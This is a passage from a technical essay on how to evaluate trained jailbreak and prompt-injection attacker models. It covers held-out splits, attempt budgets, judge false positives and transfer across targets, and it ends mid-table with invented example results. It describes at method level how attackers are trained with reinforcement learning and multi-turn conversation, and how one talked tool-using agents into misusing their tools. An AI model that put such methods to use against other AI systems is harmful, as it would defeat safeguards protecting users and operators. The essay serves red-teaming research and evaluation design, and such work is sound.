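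The number of attempts matters in the same way. Suppose that 10 of 40 stored attempts succeed on every seen behaviour and 2 of 40 on every held-out one. With *s* successes among *M* stored attempts, the expected success on a budget of *n* is 1 − C(M − s, n)/C(M, n), which gives:

| Attempts allowed | Seen | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 55 points |
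| 20 | 100% | 76% | 24 points |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Practice has made the attacker five times as efficient per attempt. A paper that reported only the bottom row would show no benefit, and one that reported only five attempts would show a very large one. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − s/M)^n is not a safe substitute because, as Limbach and colleagues prove, its results are too low on average. For the held-out behaviours with 20 attempts, it gives 64% instead of 76%.

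### When the judge is wrong

The false positives that push best-of-k scores towards 100% also distort the gap. If the judge wrongly passes a fraction ε of harmless responses, independently each time, but never misses a real success, then after *n* attempts per behaviour

measured gap = true gap × (1 − ε)^n

If the false-positive rate ε is 1% on both sets, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13 with 40 attempts and to 0.1 with 512. Unequal false-positive rates, however, create gaps. If the judge passes 1% of harmless responses on the seen topics and 0.2% on the held-out ones, an attacker that never succeeds will score 33% and 8% after 40 attempts.

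Error rates in practice can be far higher than 1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judge models wrongly flagged 37.9% of non-violating responses and missed 16.4% of violating ones. At those rates, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 9, even with a single attempt per behaviour. People also disagree, and a single person labelled most of the responses used to calculate these rates.

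In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that five kinds of attack had drawn from four models. StrongREJECT, the judge in both studies with paired scores, had scored all these responses above 0.5. Only 1,437 of the human labels, or 22%, were "harmful" (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). On a balanced selection of the same responses, four other judges performed on average only slightly better than chance.

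This is a harsher test than ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had passed, leaving out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Much of the sample also came from attacks that make many attempts, which accumulate false positives. The 22% therefore can't be applied directly to Shah and colleagues' results, although they used the same judge and threshold. Accuracy also varied widely between behaviours and between categories of harm. This matters most for a seen–held-out gap, because two sets with different topics can easily have different error rates.

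Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several judged successes per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If a fraction *p* of judged successes are real, a behaviour with *K* of them is truly broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

At *p* = 22%, this is 22% for one judged success, 71% for five and 92% for ten. Averaging over behaviours gives a corrected ASR. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

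The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge consistently misreads one topic, ten judged successes on that topic are no stronger evidence than one. Using a single value of *p* for both sets is also risky when the attacker has trained against the same judge, because the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes on the seen topics. Human reviewers should therefore label enough responses from each set to estimate *p* separately.

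Limbach and colleagues carried out a human check of this kind. For Inpainting against Circuit Breakers, the judge had passed only 65 responses at the 0.8 threshold, so an annotator could label them all, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The human labels removed about two thirds of the apparent successes, lowering the ASR from 0.367 to 0.117. Because Inpainting was the yardstick above, its 7-point difference between the sets may be an artefact of the judge, and the adjusted gap of −17 deserves little weight. IHO's score against Circuit Breakers also fell after human correction but stayed clearly above Inpainting's.

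Changing the judge can move a score by as much as the gaps between seen and held-out scores. On the held-out behaviours, replacing StrongREJECT with HarmBench's judge lowers IHO's ASR from 72% to 60% against Circuit Breakers and raises it from 45% to 53% against LAT. Even when Burzyński and colleagues ran their judge twice on the same responses, the pass/fail verdicts agreed only 92.9% of the time. Agreement between different judges ranged from 77.7% to 89.6%.

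### The minimum to report

A reader can interpret a gap only if the paper provides:

- the number of behaviours tested and broken in each set, with an interval for each score and for the gap
- how the authors chose the two sets, and which behaviours are in each
- the number of attempts per behaviour in training and in evaluation, with results for more than one evaluation budget
- both scores for each of at least three training runs
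- both scores for at least one attack trained on neither set, preferably the attacker before training
- the judge and threshold, results at a second threshold, and human labels for a sample of judged successes from each set

Each of the three research groups provides part of this. Shah and colleagues give Wilson intervals; Limbach and colleagues give yardsticks, two thresholds and a human check; and Burzyński and colleagues give three runs. The repeated runs are probably the most expensive item, but Burzyński and colleagues paid roughly $200 to train an attacker on several behaviours, so three runs would cost about $600.

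Much of the rest could fit in one file with a row for each attempt, listing the attack, training run, behaviour, set (seen or held-out) and judge's score. Readers could then recalculate the gap for any threshold or budget and compare attacks on each behaviour. The file needs no attack prompts or harmful responses, so authors who withhold those for safety could still publish it.

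## What else can be new besides the behaviour?

A held-out score depends on what the researchers held out, which so far has mostly been the behaviour. They can also hold out a whole kind of behaviour, the context around the attack, the target, or the entire task environment, and each choice corresponds to a different adversary.

| What is new in the evaluation | What the attacker practised on | Adversary the score describes |
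|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Other requests of the same kinds | Someone who reuses an attacker for one more request, such as another type of fraud |
| The kind of behaviour | Requests of other kinds | Someone who takes an attacker built for fraud and uses it to steal data |
| The context | The same goal, in other documents or conversations | Someone with one goal and many victims |
| The target | Another model | Someone who trains on a model they can query freely and attacks one they can't |
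| The task environment | Other tools, tasks and rules | Someone who brings an attacker to a system it wasn't built for |

An evaluation can change several of these at once. A low score then has several possible explanations, and the label "held-out" doesn't help a reader choose between them.

### The same goal in a new context

The held-out examples in the "Hacked!" experiment by Shah and colleagues were new only in their context, because the attacker always tried to elicit the same word. All the tasks, seen and held-out, came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of ordinary instructions.

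The rest of the set-up also suited that one goal. The attacker's instructions included four sample injections, drawn at random from sixteen hand-written ones, and the samples printed in the paper are all requests for that word. Hand-written injections succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on these models, presumably without a defence. The attacker therefore began training with wording that often worked and had to get it past the defence.

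The held-out scores were close to the seen ones, which shows that the learned wording also works when the surrounding documents and tasks are unfamiliar. The scores are not evidence that the same attacker could make a model forward an email or delete a file.

Both scores in this experiment therefore describe an adversary with a fixed goal, but only the seen score assumes that the adversary knows the context in advance. The held-out score fits a criminal who hides one instruction on a thousand web pages and can't know what each visitor's AI assistant will be doing when it reads the page. If a company's assistant summarises the same report every night, an adversary who learns the prompt can practise on it, so the seen score is closer.

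### New kinds of goal

Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker they built at NVIDIA a harder test. They took its goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for known faults. For each fault, garak has a *probe*, which is designed to provoke it, and a *detector*, a program that checks the response for it. The researchers used descriptions of what the probes were meant to achieve, but not the probes' prompts. They trained the attacker on one list of goals and tested it on a second, for which they chose goals that content-safety datasets rarely or never cover.

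Training worked as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, read a goal and wrote specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. For a goal such as producing malware, an example might be a script that deletes a user's files.
2. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 instructions for the attacker.
3. The attacker, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, wrote an attack for each instruction, and a judge model applied the rubric to the target's response.
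4. GRPO updated the attacker, with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that didn't contain a readable attack.

Anyone with a new goal can repeat the first step. The test used 1,000 fresh instructions for the training goals and 29,400 for the new goals.

The attacker's success rate fell from 85% on the training goals to 29% on the new ones, but this drop exaggerates the effect of the new goals because the judge changed too. A model with a rubric scored the training goals, while garak's detectors scored the new ones. Many of these detectors search for fixed patterns, so they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, and they sometimes count an unusual refusal as a success.

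The attacker also scored zero on some of the new goals for a reason unrelated to its skill. The model that wrote the instructions had changed the goal so much that the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the detector checked for. The untrained attacker also scored zero on these goals.

Comparing these scores with the untrained attacker's 34% and 21% avoids most of these problems, because each comparison uses a single judge. Training multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on familiar kinds of goal and by 1.4 on new ones. Some of what the attacker learned was general, but most of it was specific to the training list.

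The attacker might have learned more if training had stopped at a different point. Padmakumar and colleagues chose the version that did best on validation examples of the familiar goals. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, scored 38% on the new goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier, and they suspect overfitting after the first pass. A developer testing for kinds of misuse that nobody has listed yet therefore can't rely on familiar goals to pick the best attacker. But choosing the 38% version because of its score on the new goals would count as tuning on them.

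### New targets

Combining seen and new behaviours with seen and new targets gives four cases, each with its own adversary.

| | Target used in training | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Seen behaviour | A fixed-goal adversary with free access to the target, such as someone running an open model on their own computer | A fixed-goal adversary who has to practise elsewhere, for instance because the provider bans accounts |
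| New behaviour | A reusing adversary who keeps attacking one model, such as a seller of jailbreaks for a popular chatbot | Someone who downloads a published attacker and uses it on a different model |

Shah and colleagues' paired jailbreak scores belong in the left column. The main studies of transfer between models go at the bottom right, because they change both the behaviours and the target. Researchers have measured very little at the top right, although a provider with strict bans pushes its most determined adversaries into that position.

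Filling all four cells would show how much of the benefit of practice depends on the target. Suppose an attacker scores 60% on seen behaviours and 30% on held-out ones against the target it trained on, but 35% and 30% against a new target. If the two sets of behaviours are equally difficult on both targets, practice adds 30 points on the old target and only 5 on the new one. The other 25 points came from wordings that work only on the training target. Such a loss is plausible, because Chang and colleagues found that models with the same training data can break on different jailbreaks.

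It also matters whether the adversary carries over a finished prompt or the attacker itself, because only an attacker that reads the new target's responses can adjust to them. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, then replayed its attacks on each model against the other eight. The attacks often failed on the other models, although the attacker that wrote them could successfully attack all nine. In another test, they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against GPT versions it had not trained on, and these succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This second test comes about as close to the top-right cell as any of these studies, but it measures how well old prompts work, not what GPT-Red could have done with a few queries to each new model.

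#### Transfer between weak and strong targets

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues used IHO attackers trained on one target model against other models, on held-out behaviours with 512 attempts each. Transfer worked best between models of similar robustness, and an attacker trained on one strongly defended model usually did well against another.

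When the two models differed greatly in robustness, attack success fell in both directions. As expected, attackers trained on weak models were ineffective against strong ones, but attackers trained on strong models also did worse against weak ones. Limbach and colleagues attribute the second result to the attackers having adapted to defences the weaker model didn't have. A test against a strong model therefore doesn't necessarily show how an attacker will perform against weaker ones.

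One of their own results is an exception. They attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed filter, with 128 attempts per behaviour. An IHO attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0% of behaviours, while one trained on the less robust open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. The percentages are consistent with a test on the 40 held-out behaviours, in which case the difference would be only three behaviours. Even so, the attacker trained without GLM did at least about as well as the one trained on it. Limbach and colleagues suggest that the Qwen attacker learned more because Qwen complied more often, so more of the training attempts received a useful score.

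#### Conversations transfer better than single messages

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers against GPT-4.1 with a form of GRPO they call AdvGRPO. One version sends a single message. Another holds a conversation of up to five turns and reads each reply before writing the next message. They tested both on behaviours that the attackers hadn't practised, against GPT-4.1 and three models absent from training. These are the success rates of the attackers built on Qwen2.5-14B:

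| Target | Single message, AdvBench | Single message, HarmBench | Conversation, AdvBench | Conversation, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (used in training) | 79.1% | 79.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 61.0% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.1% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 86.0% |

The AdvBench behaviours come from the same list as the training ones, while HarmBench is a separate list. Against the three new targets, the conversational attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of behaviours. Compared with its results against GPT-4.1, its average was about the same on AdvBench and 5.5 points lower on HarmBench. The single-message attacker dropped 6 points on AdvBench and 14 on HarmBench.

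A likely reason is that the conversational attacker can learn things about the target during the attack that it didn't learn in training. The new targets were much smaller models than GPT-4.1, but they can't simply have been easier to attack, because the single-message attacker did worse on all of them.

The high transfer scores don't come entirely from training. Before training, the same 14B model with the same instructions and five turns succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 60% of the time. Measuring what training on GPT-4.1 contributed against Gemma would also require the untrained attacker's score against Gemma.

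#### Training on more than one target

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared attackers trained on one target with an attacker trained on two. Their method, TRACE, also trains on conversations of up to five turns. It removes each earlier turn from a successful conversation, checks whether the final answer is still harmful, and gives more credit to the turns that mattered. All the attackers started from Qwen2.5-3B and were trained on AdvBench. The table gives success rates for a single conversation, averaged over three other lists of harmful requests.

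| Target | Attacker trained on this target only | Attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Average | 85.0% | 87.1% |

The mixed attacker was not trained against Qwen2.5-7B, yet on that model it came within 1.3 points of the attacker trained on it alone. It beat the attackers trained on each of the other two targets alone.

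An attacker trained on a single target could transfer badly to another. The attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0% of HarmBench requests against Llama, compared with 79.7% for the attacker trained on Llama. He and colleagues had found that attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely recovered from an early refusal, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5-7B often did. An attacker that has learned to be very cautious at first may waste turns on a model that doesn't require caution, much as IHO's attackers did when they moved from strong targets to weak ones.

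The mixed attacker also reached 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models it had not trained on. These figures aren't comparable with the table because the attacker was allowed five conversations per request and a different judge scored the results. He and colleagues credit both the variety and the strength of the two training targets, but their comparison can't separate these factors because they didn't train an attacker on a pair of weak models.

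Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern at a much larger scale. An attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while one trained against many different models did better by probing each for its particular weaknesses. For an adversary who expects to face unfamiliar models, the variety of targets in training may therefore matter as much as the variety of behaviours.

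### New tasks in a familiar environment

When the target is an agent that uses tools, its environment includes those tools, the data they can access and the rules of the interaction. Holding out tasks is much easier than holding out an entire environment.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) studied Slingshot, an attacker without tools that tries to talk another AI agent into misusing the tools it has. The target agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B, worked in AgentDojo, a simulated setting with banking, travel, Slack and office tools. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, so the success rate didn't depend on a judge model.

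The researchers wrote scenarios by hand and expanded them into 575 tasks by changing details and phrasing, for example replacing one kind of identity number with another. They ran an untrained attacker 100 times on each task. They trained on 70 tasks where it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time, and tested on 41 where it succeeded at least once but no more than 6% of the time.

Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on the test tasks, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model with adversarial instructions. The untrained model's rate is so low because the researchers chose tasks that an untrained attacker nearly always failed. That choice can't explain Slingshot's 67.0%, but it means the fortyfold difference may not be typical of ordinary tasks. With ten attempts, Slingshot's success rate rose only to 80.4%, so about a fifth of the tasks must have been nearly immune.

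These tasks were new, but the environment, tools and target were the same as in training. Because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty, variants of one scenario could appear in both sets. Slingshot had also converged on a single approach, short commands in the style of a system instruction, which would suit many tasks in the same setting. Nellessen and Kachman leave transfer to other environments for future work. The 67.0% therefore applies to an attacker that has already trained against this kind of agent and is given new tasks.

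The target did change, with very uneven results. The figures below come from the 41 test tasks and a version of Slingshot trained to attack in a single message.

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, adversarial instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
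| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% against Gemini is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because plain requests from an untrained model got 40.7%. On the last three targets, the trained attacker did worse than the untrained model with adversarial instructions. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts but only 62% of that untrained model's. An approach that works on one target can be one that another has learned to refuse, so a low score on a new target may only mean that the attacker is badly matched to it.

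### Learning from one test task to the next

Wallace and colleagues came closer to testing a new environment when they gave GPT-Red ten held-out data-theft scenarios. The target was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, running on GPT-5.4 mini. The *harness*, the software that gives the attacker its tools and returns the results of its attempts, differed from the one used in training. But stealing data was one of GPT-Red's training goals, so the kind of behaviour was not new.

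GPT-Red worked through the ten scenarios one at a time, choosing which to attack next and applying lessons from earlier attempts. The researchers ran it three times from a fresh start and did the same with GPT-5.5, the model they had trained it from. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

At the first scenario, everything the researchers held out is still new to GPT-Red. By the second, it has seen how this agent responds and how the harness works. Its weights haven't changed, but its notes contain feedback from the target, which training would also have used. A scenario it hasn't tried is still held out, because it has never practised on it, but the agent and the harness are no longer new. An attacker that chooses its own order can also use the easy scenarios as practice for the hard ones.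 If it returns to a scenario after failing, that scenario is no longer held out either.

This is realistic, since a person attacking a company's coding agent would also learn from each attempt and carry that knowledge from one goal to the next. But the result describes a campaign against one system, so it doesn't measure the chance of success on a single new task.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success on each scenario until it first succeeds, and then a 60% chance on each remaining scenario because of what it learned. Over ten scenarios it will succeed on 4.2 on average, or 42%. Its chance is 20% on the first scenario and 55% on the tenth, so the 42% describes neither. Results also vary more from run to run than they would if each scenario had an independent 42% chance. About 11% of runs would end without a success, compared with 0.4% in the independent case. Three runs of ten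 scenarios are therefore closer to three independent observations than to thirty.

Carrying lessons between scenarios also makes it harder to say why GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5. GPT-Red may write better attacks, or it may learn more from its earlier ones, and a running total of successes can't separate the two. Researchers could test this by running both attackers again and clearing their notes after each scenario. The new runs would show how well an adversary with one new goal would do, and comparing them with the original runs would measure how much each attacker gained from what it learned during the test.

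## How should a held-out split be built?

Behaviours set aside from a list may not stay held out, because the attacker may train on a reworded copy of the same request, or a researcher may choose the attacker's settings by looking at the test results. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them, and most have to happen before the attacker makes its first attempt.

### Group near-duplicates

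If a list contains two wordings of the same request, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. In a split like Paulus and colleagues', with 60% of the instructions in training, a test instruction's only near-duplicate has a 60% chance of being in the training set. If the instruction has two near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 84%.

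Such leaks make the attacker look more reusable than it is. If a fraction *d* of the supposedly held-out behaviours are really seen ones, then

measured held-out score = (1 − d) × H + d × S

where H and S are the true held-out and seen scores. With S at 60%, H at 20% and a fifth of the test leaked, the measured held-out score is 28%, and a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 32.

AdvBench needs this check because researchers often train and test on it. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues took one of their two test sets from the same AdvBench list as their training behaviours. Nellessen and Kachman's tasks for tool-using agents pose a similar risk because many are variants of one scenario.

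Software that compares wording can find possible duplicates, but a person has to review them because similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar request. *xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that are worded alike but have opposite intent. A more direct check is whether the judge would count a successful response to one behaviour as a success on another. If so, the two are duplicates for the purposes of the evaluation.

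The researcher can delete all but one of each set of duplicates. Closely related requests, such as phishing emails aimed at customers of two different banks, can stay in the list as long as the whole group goes on the same side of the split.

It's best to remove unusable behaviours before the split, so that the removal can't favour either set. Burzyński and colleagues dropped one of their 48 behaviours, a chemical weapon, because even a copy of the target with weakened refusals hadn't given a high-scoring response. They then split the other 47.

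### Split by behaviour, not by prompt

Each behaviour has to go to one side of the split together with all its prompts, responses and judge scores. An attacker writes many prompts for each behaviour. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, for example, Limbach and colleagues' IHO attacker wrote about 256 per behaviour in every training cycle. If they had set aside a random fifth of those prompts as a test set, each behaviour would still have had about 205 prompts in training. The result would be a seen score, because it would measure how well the attacker writes new prompts for behaviours it was trained on.

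Padmakumar and colleagues kept this distinction clear by reporting fresh instructions for practised goals separately from new goals.

For prompt injection, what to split by depends on the claim being tested. Shah and colleagues split by task, but a claim about new goals would require splitting by goal.

### Balance the categories

IHO's behaviours come from JailbreakBench. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes it as ten categories of ten behaviours, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Limbach and colleagues randomly picked six behaviours from each category for training and left four for the test. They published the index numbers, so anyone can reproduce the split. Both sets have the same mix of topics, so a gap between their results can't arise because one contains more fraud requests. A purely random choice of 60 behaviours would typically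 have put four to eight from each category in training.

Balancing the categories matters more when the training set is small. A random draw of 15 behaviours from JailbreakBench's 100 would leave an average of 1.8 categories with no seen behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained their jailbreak attackers on 15 behaviours from a different list, HarmBench, and don't describe how they chose them.

Burzyński and colleagues split 47 behaviours purely at random, with 8 for training and 39 held out. All 47 concern weapons or illegal drugs, so the list is roughly as narrow as one or two categories of a general benchmark. Even so, a random draw of eight can miss a whole type of request. If 10 of the 47 had been about explosives, there would have been a 12% chance of drawing none of them for training. The three training runs per method all used the same eight behaviours, so averaging over the runs doesn't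 remove the effect of which eight were drawn.

Two behaviours in one category can still differ greatly in difficulty. A researcher can allow for this by running an untrained attacker on the whole list, ranking the behaviours within each category by the attacker's success rate, and dividing neighbours in the ranking between the seen and held-out sets. Burzyński and colleagues could have used their preliminary test for hard behaviours in this way. Researchers should use the results only to make the split, because if the results also influence the attacker's settings, the held-out behaviours become tuning data.

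### Keep some categories out entirely

In a stratified split, every held-out behaviour shares a category with some of the training behaviours. To measure how the attacker performs on an unfamiliar kind of request, the researcher has to keep whole categories out of training and report the results on them separately.

A JailbreakBench split could use eight categories for training and the other two for testing. Training five attackers, each with a different pair held out, would allow testing on every category once. Burzyński and colleagues paid roughly $200 for a training run on several behaviours, so five runs at that price would cost about $1,000.

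Another option is to test on a different dataset. Lee and colleagues trained on 80 AdvBench instructions, used 20 more for validation, and ran the final test on 100 instructions from a separate dataset, MaliciousInstruct. Their attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to choose among ten rewriting templates, and another language model does the rewriting. They trained it against Qwen2.5-7B only. For comparison, they chose templates at random.

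| Target | Trained choice of template | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 80% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 73% |

A dataset-level test needs an untrained version of the attacker as a baseline. Lee and colleagues' trained attacker had an 80% success rate on AdvBench, an unfamiliar dataset, but random choice did nearly as well on three of the four targets. Most of that success therefore came from the templates and the rewriting model, which they hadn't trained on AdvBench.

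A second dataset differs from the first in several ways, including topics, phrasing and difficulty, and any of these could cause a drop in the score. Holding out categories from a single list changes mainly the topic. Two datasets may also share requests, so the search for near-duplicates has to cover both.

### Set aside behaviours for tuning

Training produces many versions of an attacker, and researchers must choose which to report. Choosing the version with the highest test score inflates the reported success rate. Suppose that ten saved versions (checkpoints) all have a true success rate of 30%, and the researcher scores each on 40 held-out behaviours. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average 41%. Checkpoints from one run usually succeed on many of the same behaviours, so the real inflation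 would be smaller. A third set of behaviours, used only for such choices, avoids this problem.

Limbach and colleagues write that they stop each training cycle when the average judge score on "a held-out eval set" stops improving. However, their pseudocode calculates this average on fresh prompts for the training behaviours, and their settings table lists the same 60 behaviours for this stage. The evaluation set therefore seems to be held out by prompt, not by behaviour. This doesn't contaminate the 40 test behaviours, which they say they didn't use for training or for choosing settings. But it selects the checkpoint that is best at the training behaviours, which may not be the best one for new behaviours. Padmakumar and colleagues found such a difference between familiar and new goals.

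Most of IHO's other settings appear to come from experiments on ten behaviours, one per category, all from the training split. Tuning this way takes little compute and leaves the test set untouched, although the attacker later trains on those ten behaviours as well.

A tuning set also has to be large enough for its results to guide a choice. Lee and colleagues used their 20 validation instructions when they chose how to weight the two parts of the attacker's reward. One part favours prompts that resemble harmless ones inside a language model, and the other favours prompts that keep the original intent. With a weight of 0.1 on the first part, the attacker succeeded on 91% of training instructions and 88% of validation instructions. With 0.2, it succeeded on 98% and 69%. They chose 0.2, which did better on the training instructions. The validation results favoured 0.1, but the 19-point difference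 is only about four instructions out of 20, so it was weak evidence for choosing between the two weights.

Burzyński and colleagues compared settings for one of their training methods on a single behaviour, another chemical weapon. Of the 17 combinations they tried, one succeeded on 20% of attempts, another on 0.8%, and the rest never succeeded. They used the first in their main experiments. The behaviour appears to come from the same pool as the 47, but they don't report whether it was seen or held out. A behaviour assigned at random would have had an 83% chance of being held out. One behaviour out of 39 can directly move the held-out average by at most 2.6 points, but the choice of settings could matter much more, since most of the alternatives never succeeded. They used fixed numbers of training steps instead of picking the best checkpoint, which avoids the problem if they chose those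 numbers before seeing any held-out results.

Early trials count as tuning too, so a strictly held-out set should exclude any behaviour used in them. Shah and colleagues settled on 15 training behaviours after early trials with 100. If those were the same 100 behaviours as in the final evaluation, the 85 held-out ones influenced the design. The effect is probably small, because the final attackers were not trained on them.

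Defences also need tuning sets. Shah and colleagues held back 10 of the 100 behaviours reserved for training the defences and chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on those 10, which kept the choice separate from the behaviours the attackers later faced. They also mention that, on Phi-4-reasoning, the BCT settings that preserved the model's ordinary abilities weakened its defence against trained prompt-injection attackers. They must have attacked more than one version of the defence to learn this. If they did so on the test tasks, the reported scores are for a defence selected partly on those tasks.

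### Separate the starting examples and stored prompts

An attacker can keep information about a behaviour both in its weights and outside them. Many attackers receive example prompts, and some receive their own past successes.

Shah and colleagues took their jailbreak attacker's starting examples from 100 behaviours that appear in neither its training set nor its test set. This is good practice, because an example written for a test behaviour would reveal part of the answer. But if those 100 come from the same 200 HarmBench behaviours as the rest of the experiment, they must be the half on which the defences trained. Both the examples and much of the defences' training data are jailbreaks written by or modelled on PAIR, the search method mentioned earlier. The attacker may therefore have started with examples in the style that the defences had learned to resist.

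The attacker's successful prompts are harder to keep separate, because the program shares them across behaviours. From the second round of a session, the attacker sees three examples. At most one comes from the store for the current behaviour, and the others come from the stores for other behaviours, to encourage transfer between behaviours. If the stores hold too few prompts, the program goes back to the starting examples.

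Shah and colleagues don't say what happens to the stores in the final evaluation. The evaluation has the same sessions and rounds as training, so the stores may well have remained in use. The held-out score has a different meaning under each of three possibilities.

| Stored prompts during the final test | Adversary the held-out score describes |
|---|---|
| Deleted | Someone who has only the trained attacker |
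| Kept from training, with no additions | Someone who also has the prompts that worked on the training behaviours |
| Kept, with new successes added | Someone working through a list of goals, whose later attempts benefit from earlier successes |

In the last case, a prompt that works on one held-out behaviour can become an example for the next. The score then depends on the order of the behaviours, and the eight sessions on each behaviour may no longer be independent.

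A kept store would also raise the seen score. Measuring that score with and without the stores would separate what the attacker learned in its weights from what it can copy. For BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, this would show with little effort how much of the 61-point gap comes from the stores.

Other parts of an attacker can also bring in data. For their direct reinforcement learning baseline, Burzyński and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker to stop it refusing to write jailbreaks. They describe the same procedure as for the target's compliant copy, which was trained on 2,704 harmful and borderline requests from five public lists. This fine-tuning did not teach the attacker to attack the held-out behaviours, but a careful researcher would still check whether those behaviours appear in the lists.

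### Record what the defence trained on

So far, "seen" has meant only that the attacker was trained on a behaviour. A defence is also trained on particular behaviours, and it may resist attacks on those better than attacks on others. Each test behaviour therefore falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the attacker, the defence, both or neither were trained on it.

| | The attacker practised on it | New to the attacker |
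|---|---|---|
| **The defence trained on it** | A fixed-goal adversary whose goal the developer anticipated | A reusing adversary with a request the developer anticipated |
| **New to the defence** | A fixed-goal adversary whose goal the developer didn't anticipate | A reusing adversary with a request the developer didn't anticipate |

A defence usually looks best on behaviours that it has trained on and the attacker hasn't. The hardest test is usually on behaviours that only the attacker has trained on. To measure how much training on a behaviour helps the attacker, a researcher should compare two groups of behaviours that differ only in whether the attacker trained on them.

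Shah and colleagues used half of their 200 HarmBench behaviours for the defences and the other half for the attackers, so their jailbreak scores are all in the bottom row.

HarmBench's official division into development and test behaviours doesn't separate the attacker's training behaviours from the defence's, because the same rule applies to both. If both train on the development set, the seen score covers behaviours that both have trained on, and the held-out score covers behaviours that neither has. The attacker's training raises the seen score while the defence's training lowers it, so the two effects can cancel and leave no visible gap between the seen and held-out scores. Researchers can avoid this and still follow the official rule by dividing the 100 development behaviours between the attacker and the defence.

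When someone else trained the defence, the evaluator may not know which row applies. Limbach and colleagues attacked ready-made versions of Circuit Breakers and LAT, and the gaps between seen and held-out scores had opposite signs. One possible reason is that the developers trained the two defences on different requests. If the Circuit Breakers data resembled the 60 seen behaviours more closely than the 40 held-out ones, this would have lowered IHO's seen score. Comparing each defence's training data with the two lists of behaviours would test this explanation without any new attacks.

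### A complete split of 200 behaviours

Suppose a researcher wants to train both a defence and an attacker, and has 200 behaviours in ten categories of 20, with near-duplicates already removed or grouped. The researcher picks two categories at random and uses them only in the final test. The researcher then divides each of the other eight categories in the same way, keeping related behaviours together even if this changes a count by one.

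| Use | Per category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Defence training only | 3 | 24 |
| Defence and attacker training | 2 | 16 |
| Attacker training only | 5 | 40 |
| Defence tuning | 1 | 8 |
| Attacker tuning | 3 | 24 |
| Attacker's starting examples | 1 | 8 |
| Final test, familiar categories | 5 | 40 |
| Final test, two new categories | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **200** |

The defence trains on 40 behaviours and the attacker on 56, with 16 in common. Another 40 behaviours, used for tuning and starting examples, never appear in the results. The other 160, including those used for training, all get a final score because they fill the four groups in the previous table. With Shah and colleagues' budgets of 120 training attempts and 40 evaluation attempts per behaviour, the attacker would make 6,720 attempts in training and 6,400 in the final evaluation.

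The tuning sets are small, so the researcher can use them to rule out a setting that fails outright, but not to pick the best of several good ones. The researcher could do the finer tuning on another dataset, after checking it for duplicates. If the defence already exists and its training data contain none of these behaviours, the researcher can add the 24 reserved for training it and the 8 reserved for tuning it to the final test. That would raise the number of held-out behaviours in familiar categories from 40 to 72.

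Here are some invented results for the full design:

| | The attacker practised on it | New to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **The defence trained on it** | 5 of 16 (31%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
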